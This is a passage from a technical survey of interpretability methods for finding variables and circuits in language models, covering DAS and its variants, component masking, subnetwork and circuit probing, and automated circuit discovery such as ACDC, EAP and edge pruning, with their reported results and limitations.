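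The learned rotation has 16.8 million entries, and Wu and colleagues trained it on 20,000 examples, so it has plenty of room to fit accidents of the data. Their tests on new prompts are therefore more convincing than the original scores:

- They trained on the left boundary with a fixed bracket from $5.49 to $8.49, then tested the same subspace on $2.51 to $5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the old bracket and 0.95 on the new one.
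- They put irrelevant sentences written by GPT-4 in front of the prompt, such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams." The best IIA for the two-boundary model fell from 0.86 to 0.83.
- They asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no", and the best IIA was again 0.83. It fell mostly in the top layers at the last token, which suggests that the network combines the comparison with the choice of output word only near the end.

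The subspaces also worked on many prompts that Alpaca gets wrong. On 1,000 of these, the best IIA was 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may use the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly miss the right answer.

In successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400. Other studies that use the method report very different sizes. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the subspace for carrying a one in addition took up about half of 4,096 dimensions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a variable that distinguishes frequency bands took up about 29 dimensions in the smallest model and 12 in the largest, with an IIA of 1.0 throughout.

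These are different variables in different networks, so the sizes needn't agree. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also penalised size in its search, while the loss used by Wu and colleagues doesn't. Without a penalty, the loss doesn't directly favour the smallest subspace that works, but adding one requires the researcher to choose its strength.

Boundless DAS also requires a brute-force search over locations. Wu and colleagues ran it separately at seven layers and many token positions. Each run took about an hour and a half, and all their experiments together took roughly two weeks on 16 GPUs. They had trouble finding a suitable task too, because the open models of the time failed at most of the reasoning problems they tried.

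### Learning where to intervene

In most studies the researcher picks the token position by rule of thumb, usually the last token of the name for facts about a person or place. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network to choose the position. This network is a hypernetwork, meaning that its outputs are settings for another computation. It receives a description in words, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's activations on both prompts.

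Suppose the base prompt is "Vienna is in" and the source prompt is "I love Paris". The hypernetwork scores every pairing of a base token with a source token and picks "nna", the last piece of "Vienna", and "Paris". It also outputs a vector v, which turns a fixed set of directions R′ into a set suited to the concept:

R = R′ ( I − 2vvᵀ / vᵀv )

The bracketed expression, where I is the identity matrix, is a reflection across the hyperplane perpendicular to v. Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the new directions remain perpendicular to each other. Swapping the "country" subspace between the chosen tokens should then make the model continue the base prompt with "France".

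Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with RAVEL, a benchmark about the attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs. In RAVEL, swapping the subspace for an attribute must change the answer when the prompt asks about that attribute, and must leave the answer unchanged when the prompt asks about another one. The score is the average of the two success rates. HyperDAS scored 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS (MDAS), which trains on both requirements but always intervenes at the last token of the entity's name. A single hypernetwork for all five kinds of entity scored 80.7%. In a comparison on one attribute, HyperDAS needed about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS.

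A more powerful search also has more ways to reach a high score without finding the variable. Sun and colleagues found that the hypernetwork's input included the attribute queried in the base prompt, so it could learn to do nothing whenever that attribute differed from the one in its instructions. This would satisfy the second requirement without separating the attributes. They blocked the shortcut by hiding that part of the prompt from the hypernetwork.

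The method also needed a penalty for matching one source token to several base tokens. With too strong a penalty, it blended many activations and scored about 94% on one kind of entity, but failed completely when forced to match tokens one to one.

In three-token city names, HyperDAS nearly always read from the last token and wrote to the one before it, although a concept with a definite location should be read and overwritten in the same place. When Sun and colleagues made HyperDAS treat the prompt it reads from and the prompt it writes to alike, its score fell from 84.7% to 76.9%, barely above MDAS. Most of the fall came from verbs, while cities and physical objects improved slightly. Much of the advantage over MDAS therefore depends on letting the search use different locations for reading and writing, and this may reflect what makes patches effective rather than where Llama stores the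 attribute.

HyperDAS still works at one layer at a time. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) narrows down the layer and position before DAS learns a rotation. It patches every candidate location on a set of input pairs and records how each patch changes the output, then makes the corresponding swaps in the causal model and records how its answers change. A standard optimal transport algorithm matches each variable to the locations with the most similar pattern of changes, and DAS needs to search only those locations. The combined method was about as accurate as a full DAS search and ran about 3.6 times faster on binary addition and 20 times faster on multiple-choice questions.

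### What the researcher still supplies

Each version learns something that the researcher previously had to set:

| Version | What the search determines | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | Directions | Causal model; input pairs; layer; token position; number of dimensions |
| Boundless DAS | Directions; number of dimensions | Causal model; input pairs; layers and token positions to try |
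| HyperDAS | Directions; token positions | Input pairs with target answers; description of the concept; layer; number of dimensions (128 in the main tests); strength of the token-matching penalty |
| DAS guided by PLOT | Directions; best of the candidate locations | Causal model; input pairs; list of candidate locations |

Researchers must supply the variable in all of these versions, including HyperDAS. HyperDAS takes a description in ordinary language, but this only specifies which attribute the hypernetwork should look for. The training signal comes from the target answers in RAVEL, which are based on a simple, assumed causal model in which the network stores each attribute separately and looks up the one requested in the prompt.

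Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, argue that the search doesn't need the full causal model researchers have been supplying. The loss and IIA depend only on the causal model's answer after a swap, not on how it reaches that answer. So they replace the causal model with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

One of their examples has a multiple-choice base question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A. The variable is the position of the right option, which is second in the base question and fourth in the source question. The researcher lists each question's labels in order and specifies that the base question should take on the source's position, so the answer should change from C to A. The researcher doesn't have to say how the network finds the right option. They don't have to say which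 option is right either, because the search takes the source's position from the probabilities the network gives to the four labels.

The targets come from the network, so they include its mistakes, whereas a causal model like the ones for Alpaca assumes that the network is always right. Muratore and Mathis found that, on science questions, their subspaces predicted the network's answers, including wrong ones, better than subspaces trained on the correct answers.

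This removes the need for a full algorithm, but the researcher still has to guess that the network has a variable for the position of the right option and say what changing it should do. Davies and colleagues supplied something similar when they listed the effects they wanted from a mask. The amount of work saved also depends on the task. To look for the carry in an addition problem, the researcher must list the sum with the carry and the sum without it. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that this requires solving the problem first.

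## Learning which components produce a stated list of effects

A simpler search than DAS, which learns new directions, is to learn which of the network's existing components to patch, such as attention heads and MLPs. The researcher lists the effects the patch should have, and optimisation finds a small set of components that produces them.

The search considers sets of components because patching single ones can be misleading, as with the name-copying heads in the IOI task. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-70B picks out an item from a list, such as the only fruit. Here too, patching one head was often too weak to change the answer, so they trained a mask to choose a group of heads.

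### Turning a yes-or-no choice into a weight

A component is either in the set or out of it, so there is no slope for gradient descent to follow. The usual solution is a continuous relaxation, which replaces the yes-or-no choice with a weight mᵢ anywhere between 0 and 1. During training, component i outputs a mixture of its base and source activations:

aᵢ′ = (1 − mᵢ) · aᵢ(base) + mᵢ · aᵢ(source)

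A weight of 0 leaves the component unpatched, and a weight of 1 is an ordinary patch. Davies and colleagues, who call their method desiderata-based component masking, swap the meanings of 0 and 1 but use the same mixture. The base activation in the formula reflects any patches in earlier layers, because the network recomputes each layer from the patched layers before it. The source activation comes from a run with no patches.

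Each required effect, or desideratum, is a collection of triples: a base input b, a source input s and a target output t. Training minimises

L(m) = Σ_d (1/n_d) Σ ℓ(m; b, s, t) + λ · P(m)

The outer sum runs over the effects d, and the inner sum over the n_d triples for each effect. The loss ℓ measures how far the patched network's output is from the target. P(m) is a penalty on the amount of patching, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the search could include components that make no difference without worsening the objective.

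Davies and colleagues use an ℓ₀.₅ penalty, which sums the square roots of the weights. Patching one component fully (a weight of 1) gives a penalty of √1 = 1, while patching two components halfway (weights of 0.5) gives 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41. A plain sum of the weights would be 1 in both cases. The square root therefore favours a few full patches over many partial ones. They also keep every weight between 0 and 1 throughout training and round it to 0 or 1 at the end.

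### An example with three heads

Suppose a network reads the value of a named variable and later uses it, and we want to find the heads that carry the value. We can patch from a source prompt with a different value, which should change the output. We can also patch from a source prompt that gives the variable a different name, which shouldn't. These are the invented results:

| Change in the source prompt | Shift through head A | Shift through head B | Shift through head C |
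|---|---|---|---|
| Different value | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Different name | 0 | 3 | 0 |

We assume that the shifts add up when we patch several heads. One score for a mask is the wanted shift, which comes from changing the value, minus 1 for each patched head. Another score also subtracts the unwanted shift, which comes from changing the name.

| Heads in the mask | Wanted shift minus 1 per head | Unwanted shift also subtracted |
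|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | **3** |
| B | 2 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| A and B | **5** | 2 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 1 | −2 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 1 |

The search keeps A and B under the first score, but only A under the second. With three heads we can list every mask, but the relaxation finds the same masks without listing them all. The first score equals 3m_A + 2m_B − m_C, so following its slope raises the weights of A and B to 1 and lowers the weight of C to 0. The second score subtracts the unwanted shift, which changes the slope for B from 2 to −1, so B's weight also falls to 0.

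Both searches use the same network, so their results differ because of the effects we stated. Head B helps change the output when the value changes, and one search excludes it only because we specified that a head carrying the value should ignore the name.

A stronger penalty cannot replace stating the second effect. With a penalty of 3.5 per head, the first score would also have kept A alone, but only because B has the smaller effect. If the value had shifted the output by 3 through A and 4 through B, the same penalty would have kept B and dropped A.

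### Finding where LLaMA-13B fetches a value

The variable-binding study by Davies and colleagues follows the same logic. They hypothesised that some components of LLaMA-13B copy the value of x to the last token, where the model combines it with y. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the two effects they required. The base prompt sets x = 52 and y = 31 and asks for x + y.

| Required effect | Change in the source prompt | Base answer | Source answer | Target after patching |
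|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value dependence | x = 12 | 83 | 43 | 43 |
| Operation invariance | x − y instead of x + y | 83 | 21 | 83 |

Operation invariance rules out components that carry the finished answer. Patching such a component from the subtraction prompt would insert that prompt's answer, 21, whereas a component that carries only the value of x holds 52 in both prompts.

The search covered all 1,640 attention heads and MLPs in the model's 40 layers. Davies and colleagues used 90 examples for training and 90 for testing, and counted an answer as correct if its first digit was right. Training raised the logit of the source answer relative to the base answer for value dependence, and lowered it for operation invariance.

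The mask selected nine attention heads, all between layers 11 and 19, and the MLP in layer 27. When the search required only value dependence, it selected ten late MLPs between layers 18 and 36, including the one in layer 27. Davies and colleagues suggest that the late MLPs write the finished answer, which would explain why they meet this requirement but not the other.

The table gives accuracy on the test examples. The last two columns show accuracy for the same masks on multiplication, which the training data did not include.

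| Mask | Value dependence (+, −) | Operation invariance (+, −) | Value dependence (×) | Operation invariance (+, ×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patching | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Trained on value dependence only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Trained on both effects | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

For operation invariance, the unpatched model only has to solve the base problem, so 91% is its ordinary accuracy. Patching the ten components lowers this to 82%, so they are not fully independent of the operation. The multiplication results are the best evidence that the components carry a value shared by several operations, since a mask that only fit the addition and subtraction prompts would probably have done worse.

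With at most 90 test examples, however, a score of 84% is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Davies and colleagues also chose the penalty strength partly based on accuracy on held-out examples, so those scores may be slightly too high. Because only the first digit counts, a component that carried just the tens digit of x would often pass both tests.

### Choosing between rival roles

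The target doesn't have to be the answer to either prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used this to test three explanations of how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. In one base prompt, a document is in Box X, a pot is in Box Y and a cross is in Box Z, and the question is what Box X contains. In a source prompt, a book is in Box A, a cup is in Box B and a computer is in Box C, and the question is about Box C.

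Patching heads that carry the object should produce "computer". Patching heads that carry only its position, third in the list, should instead produce "cross", the third object in the base prompt. Another source prompt asks about Box Y, so patching heads that carry the box label should produce "pot".

Prakash and colleagues first found a circuit of 72 heads in four groups by patching connections, then trained one mask per role for each group. All the heads in the group that acts most directly on the output carried the object, while about 70% of the heads in two other groups carried its position. They then patched the selected heads on 500 new samples, repeated this ten times with different samples, and again found that these groups mainly carry the object and its position.

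None of the three roles fit the fourth group. Prakash and colleagues had to describe it by where its heads attend, because a mask can test only the roles that someone has listed.

Researchers can use the same method to choose among directions instead of components. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) trains masks over singular vectors, a fixed set of perpendicular directions computed from the activations. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues use masks to choose among single neurons, principal components or the directions of a sparse autoencoder. Both studies take their targets from a causal model, so masking directions this way requires researchers to specify as much in advance as DAS does.

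Unlike DAS, masking can only select from the directions it is given, which can limit the result. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applied the benchmark's masking procedure to the output of a new method for decomposing activations. On a multiple-choice task, this scored up to 15 points higher than masking the directions of a sparse autoencoder.

### Training a mask on labels

Some methods train masks on labels instead of prompt pairs. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) introduced subnetwork probing because ordinary probes may learn a task themselves instead of revealing what the network has learned. The method adds only a small classifier on top of the network and trains a mask, which sets some of the network's weights to zero, to find a subnetwork that gives the right labels.

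They tested it on BERT with three tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding grammatical links between words, and finding names of people, places and organisations. For comparison, they trained an MLP as an ordinary probe. They also ran both methods on versions of BERT with random weights, where a good probe should do badly because there is nothing to find. One version kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token before the first layer.

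| Task and method | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech: subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech: MLP probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical links: subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Grammatical links: MLP probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names: subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names: MLP probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

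Subnetworks scored higher than the MLP on the trained model in every task. Cao and colleagues also conclude that subnetworks are less able to learn a task on their own, but the evidence for this is mixed. Subnetworks scored much lower than the MLP only for names in the fully random model, and they scored slightly higher for parts of speech in both random models.

A successful subnetwork shows only that part of BERT can label names when the rest of the network is set to zero. It doesn't show that BERT normally uses those weights for the task, especially since its original training did not include labelling names.

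Circuit probing asks for labels of a different kind. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, ask the researcher to propose an intermediate variable and give its value for each input. The mask covers the neurons of a single attention or MLP block. Training tries to make the block's outputs similar when the variable has the same value and different when it doesn't. In simplified form, the loss is

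L(m) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ Σ_{j: yⱼ = yᵢ} exp(sim(uᵢ, uⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(sim(uᵢ, uₖ)) ] + λ Σ mᵢ

Here uᵢ is the masked block's output on example i, yᵢ is the variable's value on that example, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point the same way. The fraction is large when the outputs most similar to uᵢ come from examples that also have the value yᵢ.

In their first experiment, Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). The network could produce the same outputs either by squaring both numbers and subtracting or by computing (a + b) × (a − b). They trained a separate mask for each of the four possible variables, then tested whether one example per value was enough to classify the masked outputs for new inputs.

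| Proposed variable | Classification accuracy | Share of parameters in the circuit | Network's accuracy without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 99% | 53.3% | 0.8% |
| −b² | 99% | 53.5% | 0.9% |
| a + b | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| a − b | 1% | 0% | 100% |

The network evidently squares the numbers. For a + b and a − b, the penalty removed every neuron, so there was no circuit to test. Boundless DAS gave nearly the same pattern, with scores of 98%, 99%, 1% and 1%. The drop in the network's accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing more than half of a block could ruin its output regardless of what those neurons compute.

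Another experiment shows why the classification test has to come first. Lepori and colleagues trained a network to compute a² + b modulo 113, which doesn't require b². Ordinary probes still recovered b² with 100% accuracy, because b² can be calculated from b. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from recognising b alone, since pairs such as 2 and 111 have the same square modulo 113. But removing the supposed circuit for b² still destroyed the network's performance, so someone who looked only at the effect of removal would have concluded that the network uses b².

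Lepori and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for the neurons that track whether a subject is singular or plural. Removing the circuit they found in the attention block of layer 6 made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while removing random sets of the same size did not. The same search found no clear circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks there may track number redundantly, and warn that one can't yet conclude from a failed search that a real network doesn't compute a variable.

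The methods require different things of the researcher:

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Desiderata-based masking | Base inputs, source inputs and targets for each effect | The target output after patching |
| Subnetwork probing | Labels for a task | The right label from what remains of the network |
| Circuit probing | The value of a hypothesised variable for each input | Similar block outputs for equal values |

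Neither label-based method needs a rule for how the output should change after a patch. However, training with these methods does not test whether the network's own output depends on what the mask selects, so that requires a separate experiment.

### Overfitting and rounding error

A mask can fit chance patterns in its training data, and researchers often train masks on little data. Davies and colleagues fitted 1,640 weights to 90 examples, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* uses only 80 examples for each mask. Mueller and colleagues warn in their survey that overfitting and underfitting can be a serious concern when data is scarce.

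The penalty reduces overfitting, but too much of it causes underfitting. When Cao and colleagues raised its maximum strength from 1 to 25 in the experiment on finding names, the score on the fully random model fell from 30.8 to 3.4, so the mask had almost stopped learning the task by itself. The score on trained BERT also fell, from 87.9 to 72.3.

Testing on new examples catches memorisation, but those examples usually come from the same templates. Sen Sharma and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained their mask on 1,024 examples about categories of objects. The source prompt might ask for the fruit in one list, while the base prompt asks for the vehicle in another, and the target is the fruit in the base list. They patched only the heads' queries at the last token, which are the vectors that determine where each head directs its attention. Then they tried the same heads on other kinds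 of question, with 512 examples that the model answers correctly without patching:

| What the question asks for | Target chosen after patching |
|---|---|
| Object of a given category | 86% |
| Person with a given profession | 84% |
| Landmark in a given country | 58% |
| Person of a given nationality | 50% |
| Word that rhymes with another | 4% |

The success on professions suggests that the mask learned more than words for objects. The failure on rhymes shows that these heads select by meaning and aren't a general mechanism for searching lists. They also worked poorly when the question came before the list, a format in which the model relies more on marking matches as it reads. A mask trained on one format can miss the mechanism the network uses for another.

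Rounding can also change the result. Suppose ten heads each shift the output by 1 when fully patched, and training stops with all their weights at 0.4. The soft mask shifts the output by 4, but after rounding every weight is 0 and the effect disappears. Davies and colleagues report that rounding usually made little difference to their masks, and attribute this to the penalty.

Cao and colleagues reduce the problem by adding randomness during training. Each part of the mask has an adjustable number θ, and on each pass the computer draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates

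S = sigmoid( (log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β )

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2 · S − 0.1))

The constant β controls how often S lies near 0 or 1. The second line stretches S slightly past both ends and cuts off the excess, so any S below 1/12 gives a mask value of exactly 0 and any S above 11/12 gives exactly 1. Training therefore regularly runs the network with parts fully on or off. The penalty is the probability that m is above zero, averaged over all parts. For each part this probability is sigmoid(θ + β log 11), which is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same procedure, then thresholds the mask values to 0 or 1 at the end.

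Lepori and colleagues instead set the mask value m = sigmoid(βs), where s is the adjustable number, and raise β to 200 during training. With s = 0.02, m is about 0.505 when β is 1 and about 0.98 when β is 200. By the end of training, most mask values are close to 0 or 1, so replacing the sigmoid with a step function changes little.

None of these methods guarantees that the rounded mask is the best one. But if researchers compute the final scores after rounding, as Davies and colleagues did, the scores reflect any damage the rounding caused. The remaining risk is that the search missed a better set of components.

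## Finding circuits from example prompts and a score

A mask trained on a list of effects can only find components with the role that the researcher described. Circuit discovery does not require the researcher to describe what any component does. The researcher supplies prompts that produce a behaviour and a score that measures it, and the algorithm looks for a small set of connections that can produce the behaviour by themselves.

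*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes how researchers had been finding circuits by hand. The researchers chose a behaviour, a set of prompts, a score, and the units to study, such as whole attention heads or single neurons. Then they patched connections repeatedly, discarding those that made little difference. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the patching, and most later methods automate the same step.

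### ACDC

ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component it goes through the incoming connections one by one. To test a connection, it replaces what the connection carries with the value from a source input, then measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the intact network. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

D(G‖H) = Σ p_G(t) · log( p_G(t) / p_H(t) )

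where p_G(t) and p_H(t) are the probabilities that the full network G and the reduced network H give to token t, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the two networks make identical predictions and grows as they differ. ACDC removes the connection permanently if

D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. H is the network after all removals so far, so every test takes place in a network that has already lost other connections. The order of the tests can therefore matter. Conmy and colleagues found that in a two-layer network, their results depended on the order in which ACDC went through the heads of a layer.

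The threshold controls the size of the circuit, but only indirectly. One of their test cases is a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions by predicting the name of the next argument. ACDC gave these circuits for it:

| Score that ACDC used | Threshold | Connections kept | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full network) | – | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
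| KL divergence | 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| KL divergence | 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Logit difference | 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

On average, the circuit with 34 connections scores a wrong argument higher than the correct one. The threshold limits the damage from each removal, but ACDC made more than 1,300 removals here, and the small losses add up. Researchers therefore have to measure the finished circuit's faithfulness separately, and they usually try several thresholds.

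### Estimating every effect at once

ACDC needs a run of the network for each connection it tests, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects from slopes instead. For a connection from component u to component v,

estimated change in score = (u_source − u_base) · (slope of the score with respect to v's input)

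Here u_base and u_source are the outputs of u on the two inputs. Running the network forward once on each input gives these outputs for every component, and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients in training, gives all the slopes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many connections there are. The researcher averages each connection's estimates over the prompt pairs and keeps the k connections whose averages are largest in absolute value.

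The estimate is exact only if the score changes at a constant rate between the base and source activations. On the Python task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the estimates and the exact effects (R² = 0.27). For the connections with the most exaggerated estimates, they found that the score rose quickly near the base activation and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the effect.

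The slope can also be zero when patching has a large effect. Suppose the score is 4 · min(a, 1), where the activation a is 2 on the base input and 0 on the source input. Patching a lowers the score from 4 to 0, but the score is flat at a = 2, so EAP estimates no effect. With KL divergence as the score, EAP estimates no effect for every connection, because the divergence is at its minimum of 0 before any patching, and all slopes are zero at a minimum. EAP therefore needs a different score, such as the logit difference.

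Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fix this by averaging the slope over several points. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in m steps and calculate the slope at each blend:

estimated change = (u_source − u_base) · (1/m) Σₖ slope at [ x_source + (k/m)(x_base − x_source) ]

They use m = 5 steps. If a changes in proportion to the blend, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slopes at these values are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.6, so the estimate is −2 × 1.6 = −3.2. The true change is −4, and more steps would bring the estimate closer. This version, called EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), also works with KL divergence. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, it found circuits at least as faithful as those from EAP, though circuits based on exact patching were sometimes better than both.

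### Learning a mask over connections

Both versions of EAP score each connection separately. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead train a mask over all the connections together. The mask value z_ji is 1 if component i receives the current output of component j, and 0 if it receives j's output on the source input. During training the values can lie in between, so the input to component i is

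Σⱼ [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ]

where y_j is the current output of j and ỹ_j is its output on the source input. Bhaskar and colleagues use the randomised mask values that Cao and colleagues used for subnetwork probing, and round them at the end. The target is the full network's own output, so the researcher doesn't have to list any effects. The loss combines the KL divergence from this target with a term that pushes the share of removed connections towards a chosen level. Training usually settles slightly below that level, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting it above 100%.

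Edge pruning takes more memory than masking components. An ordinary transformer adds all earlier outputs together, but in edge pruning each component needs its own mixture of them, so the program has to store every output separately. Bhaskar and colleagues also found it hard to remove enough connections through training when each had only its own mask, so they added a mask value for each component that can cut all of its outgoing connections at once.

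On a version of IOI with 30 templates, the next-best method's circuit had 2.65 times as many connections as the edge pruning circuit with the same faithfulness. The researchers also applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model in which they counted 3.88 million connections. They found two circuits for evaluating logical expressions, one for prompts with instructions and one for prompts with solved examples. Each matched the full model's performance with about 0.04% of the connections, or roughly 1,550.

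Other work favours learned masks too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in networks trained to have few non-zero weights, masks gave much smaller circuits than gradient attribution at every level of performance. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines attribution with learned masks, using EAP to discard unpromising connections before edge pruning. The EAP cut-off has to be lenient because some heads in the IOI circuit matter mainly in combination with others and score low on their own.

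### What the researcher still chooses

None of these methods needs a proposed algorithm, but the circuit depends on the prompts, the replacement activations, the score and the intended size.

| Method | How it judges a connection | Score | What sets the circuit's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Patches it, with earlier removals in place | KL divergence or a task score | Threshold for each removal |
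| EAP | Activation difference times slope on the base input | Task score only | Number of connections to keep |
| EAP-IG | Activation difference times average slope | KL divergence or a task score | Number of connections to keep |
| Edge pruning | Learns its mask value along with all the others | KL divergence | Target share of connections to remove |

Writing the prompts takes the most work. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the need for matched prompt pairs has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Of the 13 discovery algorithms in their software, 11 need such pairs and the other two need only base prompts.

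Even a standard task allows more than one reasonable pair of prompts. For the IOI prompt in which John gives something to Mary, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Patching everything from the "Sally" prompt only removes the model's preference for "Mary", while patching from a prompt with Mary as the giver can reverse it.

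The best replacement activation varies by task. On the Python task, Conmy and colleagues got a much worse circuit when they replaced activations with zeros instead of source activations. It had 177 connections rather than 98, and a logit difference of −2.9 rather than 0.32. But on two tiny transformers built from known programs, ACDC did poorly with source activations and found exactly the right connections with zeros.

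The choice of score can make a search miss whole classes of components. When ACDC used the logit difference on IOI, it missed the heads that lower the correct name's logit. With KL divergence it found them, but only at very small thresholds.

### Two heads that do the same job

Redundancy causes a different kind of error, which better prompts don't necessarily fix. Suppose heads A and B both contribute to the right answer, but either one alone is enough. Each outputs 1 on the base input and 0 on the source input, and the score is 4 · min(A + B, 1).

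| Heads patched | A + B | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | −4 |

A search that patches one head at a time drops both heads, as with the two parallel routes to "Mary", and its circuit scores 0. EAP also drops both, because the score's gradient is zero when A + B = 2.

ACDC keeps only one of A and B. Suppose it removes a connection if patching it changes the score by less than 1, and it tests A first. Patching A doesn't change the score, so ACDC removes A and leaves it patched. Patching B now lowers the score from 4 to 0, so ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer with the same kind of redundancy, where ACDC kept only one of the two heads.

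The resulting circuit is perfectly faithful because one head is enough for the full score, but it is incomplete because the network uses both heads. Edge pruning is unlikely to do better, since its loss rewards small circuits that preserve the output, and a second head would add connections without improving the match. A method that looks for the smallest faithful circuit shouldn't be expected to find every mediator.

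EAP-IG finds both heads in this example. Blending the prompts lowers A and B together, so A + B passes through the values that a took in the earlier example. The average slope is again 1.6, and each head gets an estimate of −1.6. But the estimates are equal only because both heads' outputs change by the same amount between the inputs. A backup head with the same output on both inputs would get an estimate of zero.

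### Scoring heads in sets

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) addresses redundancy by patching random sets of heads. In the example above, patching any set that contains both A and B lowers the score by 4, while patching a set with only one of them has no effect. Comparing scores across many sets shows that the two heads matter together.

They add a second technique for backups that become active only when the main component fails. A standard philosophical example has Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have. Her throw seems to make no difference until we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do the same with components downstream of the patched set. They hold some of these, which they call witnesses, at their base values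 so that they can't compensate:

effect of M = Y(M at base values, W at base values) − Y(M at source values, W at base values)

Here M is the patched set, W is the set of witnesses, Y is the score, and the rest of the network recomputes. Witnesses wouldn't help with A and B, because B is already active on the base input and holding it there would keep the score at 4. They do help with the heads that copy names in GPT-2 small. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the main heads and their backups without witnesses, the backups appeared more important, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14 for the main heads. With witnesses, the main heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 against 0.60 for the backups.

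There are far too many sets to test them all, so their algorithm, JuntaLearner, learns which ones to try. It gives each head an adjustable number and repeats these steps:

1. Add random noise to the numbers and select the k heads with the highest totals.
2. Choose the witnesses at random from the components downstream, if the researcher wants any.
3. Patch the selected heads together and measure the effect.
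4. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads that make the effect larger.

The set size k starts large so that the search can find heads that matter only in combination. It then shrinks as training proceeds, to separate the important heads in a set from the rest. The gradients recorded during training determine the final ranking of heads.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is patched. They also subtracted the average damage the same patch does to other tasks, to check that a circuit is specific to its task. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations, with more weight on small circuits. Matryoshka Attribution is another learned ranking, trained by patching everything outside the circuit.

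| Method | Faithfulness | Behaviour lost when patching the circuit | Loss minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

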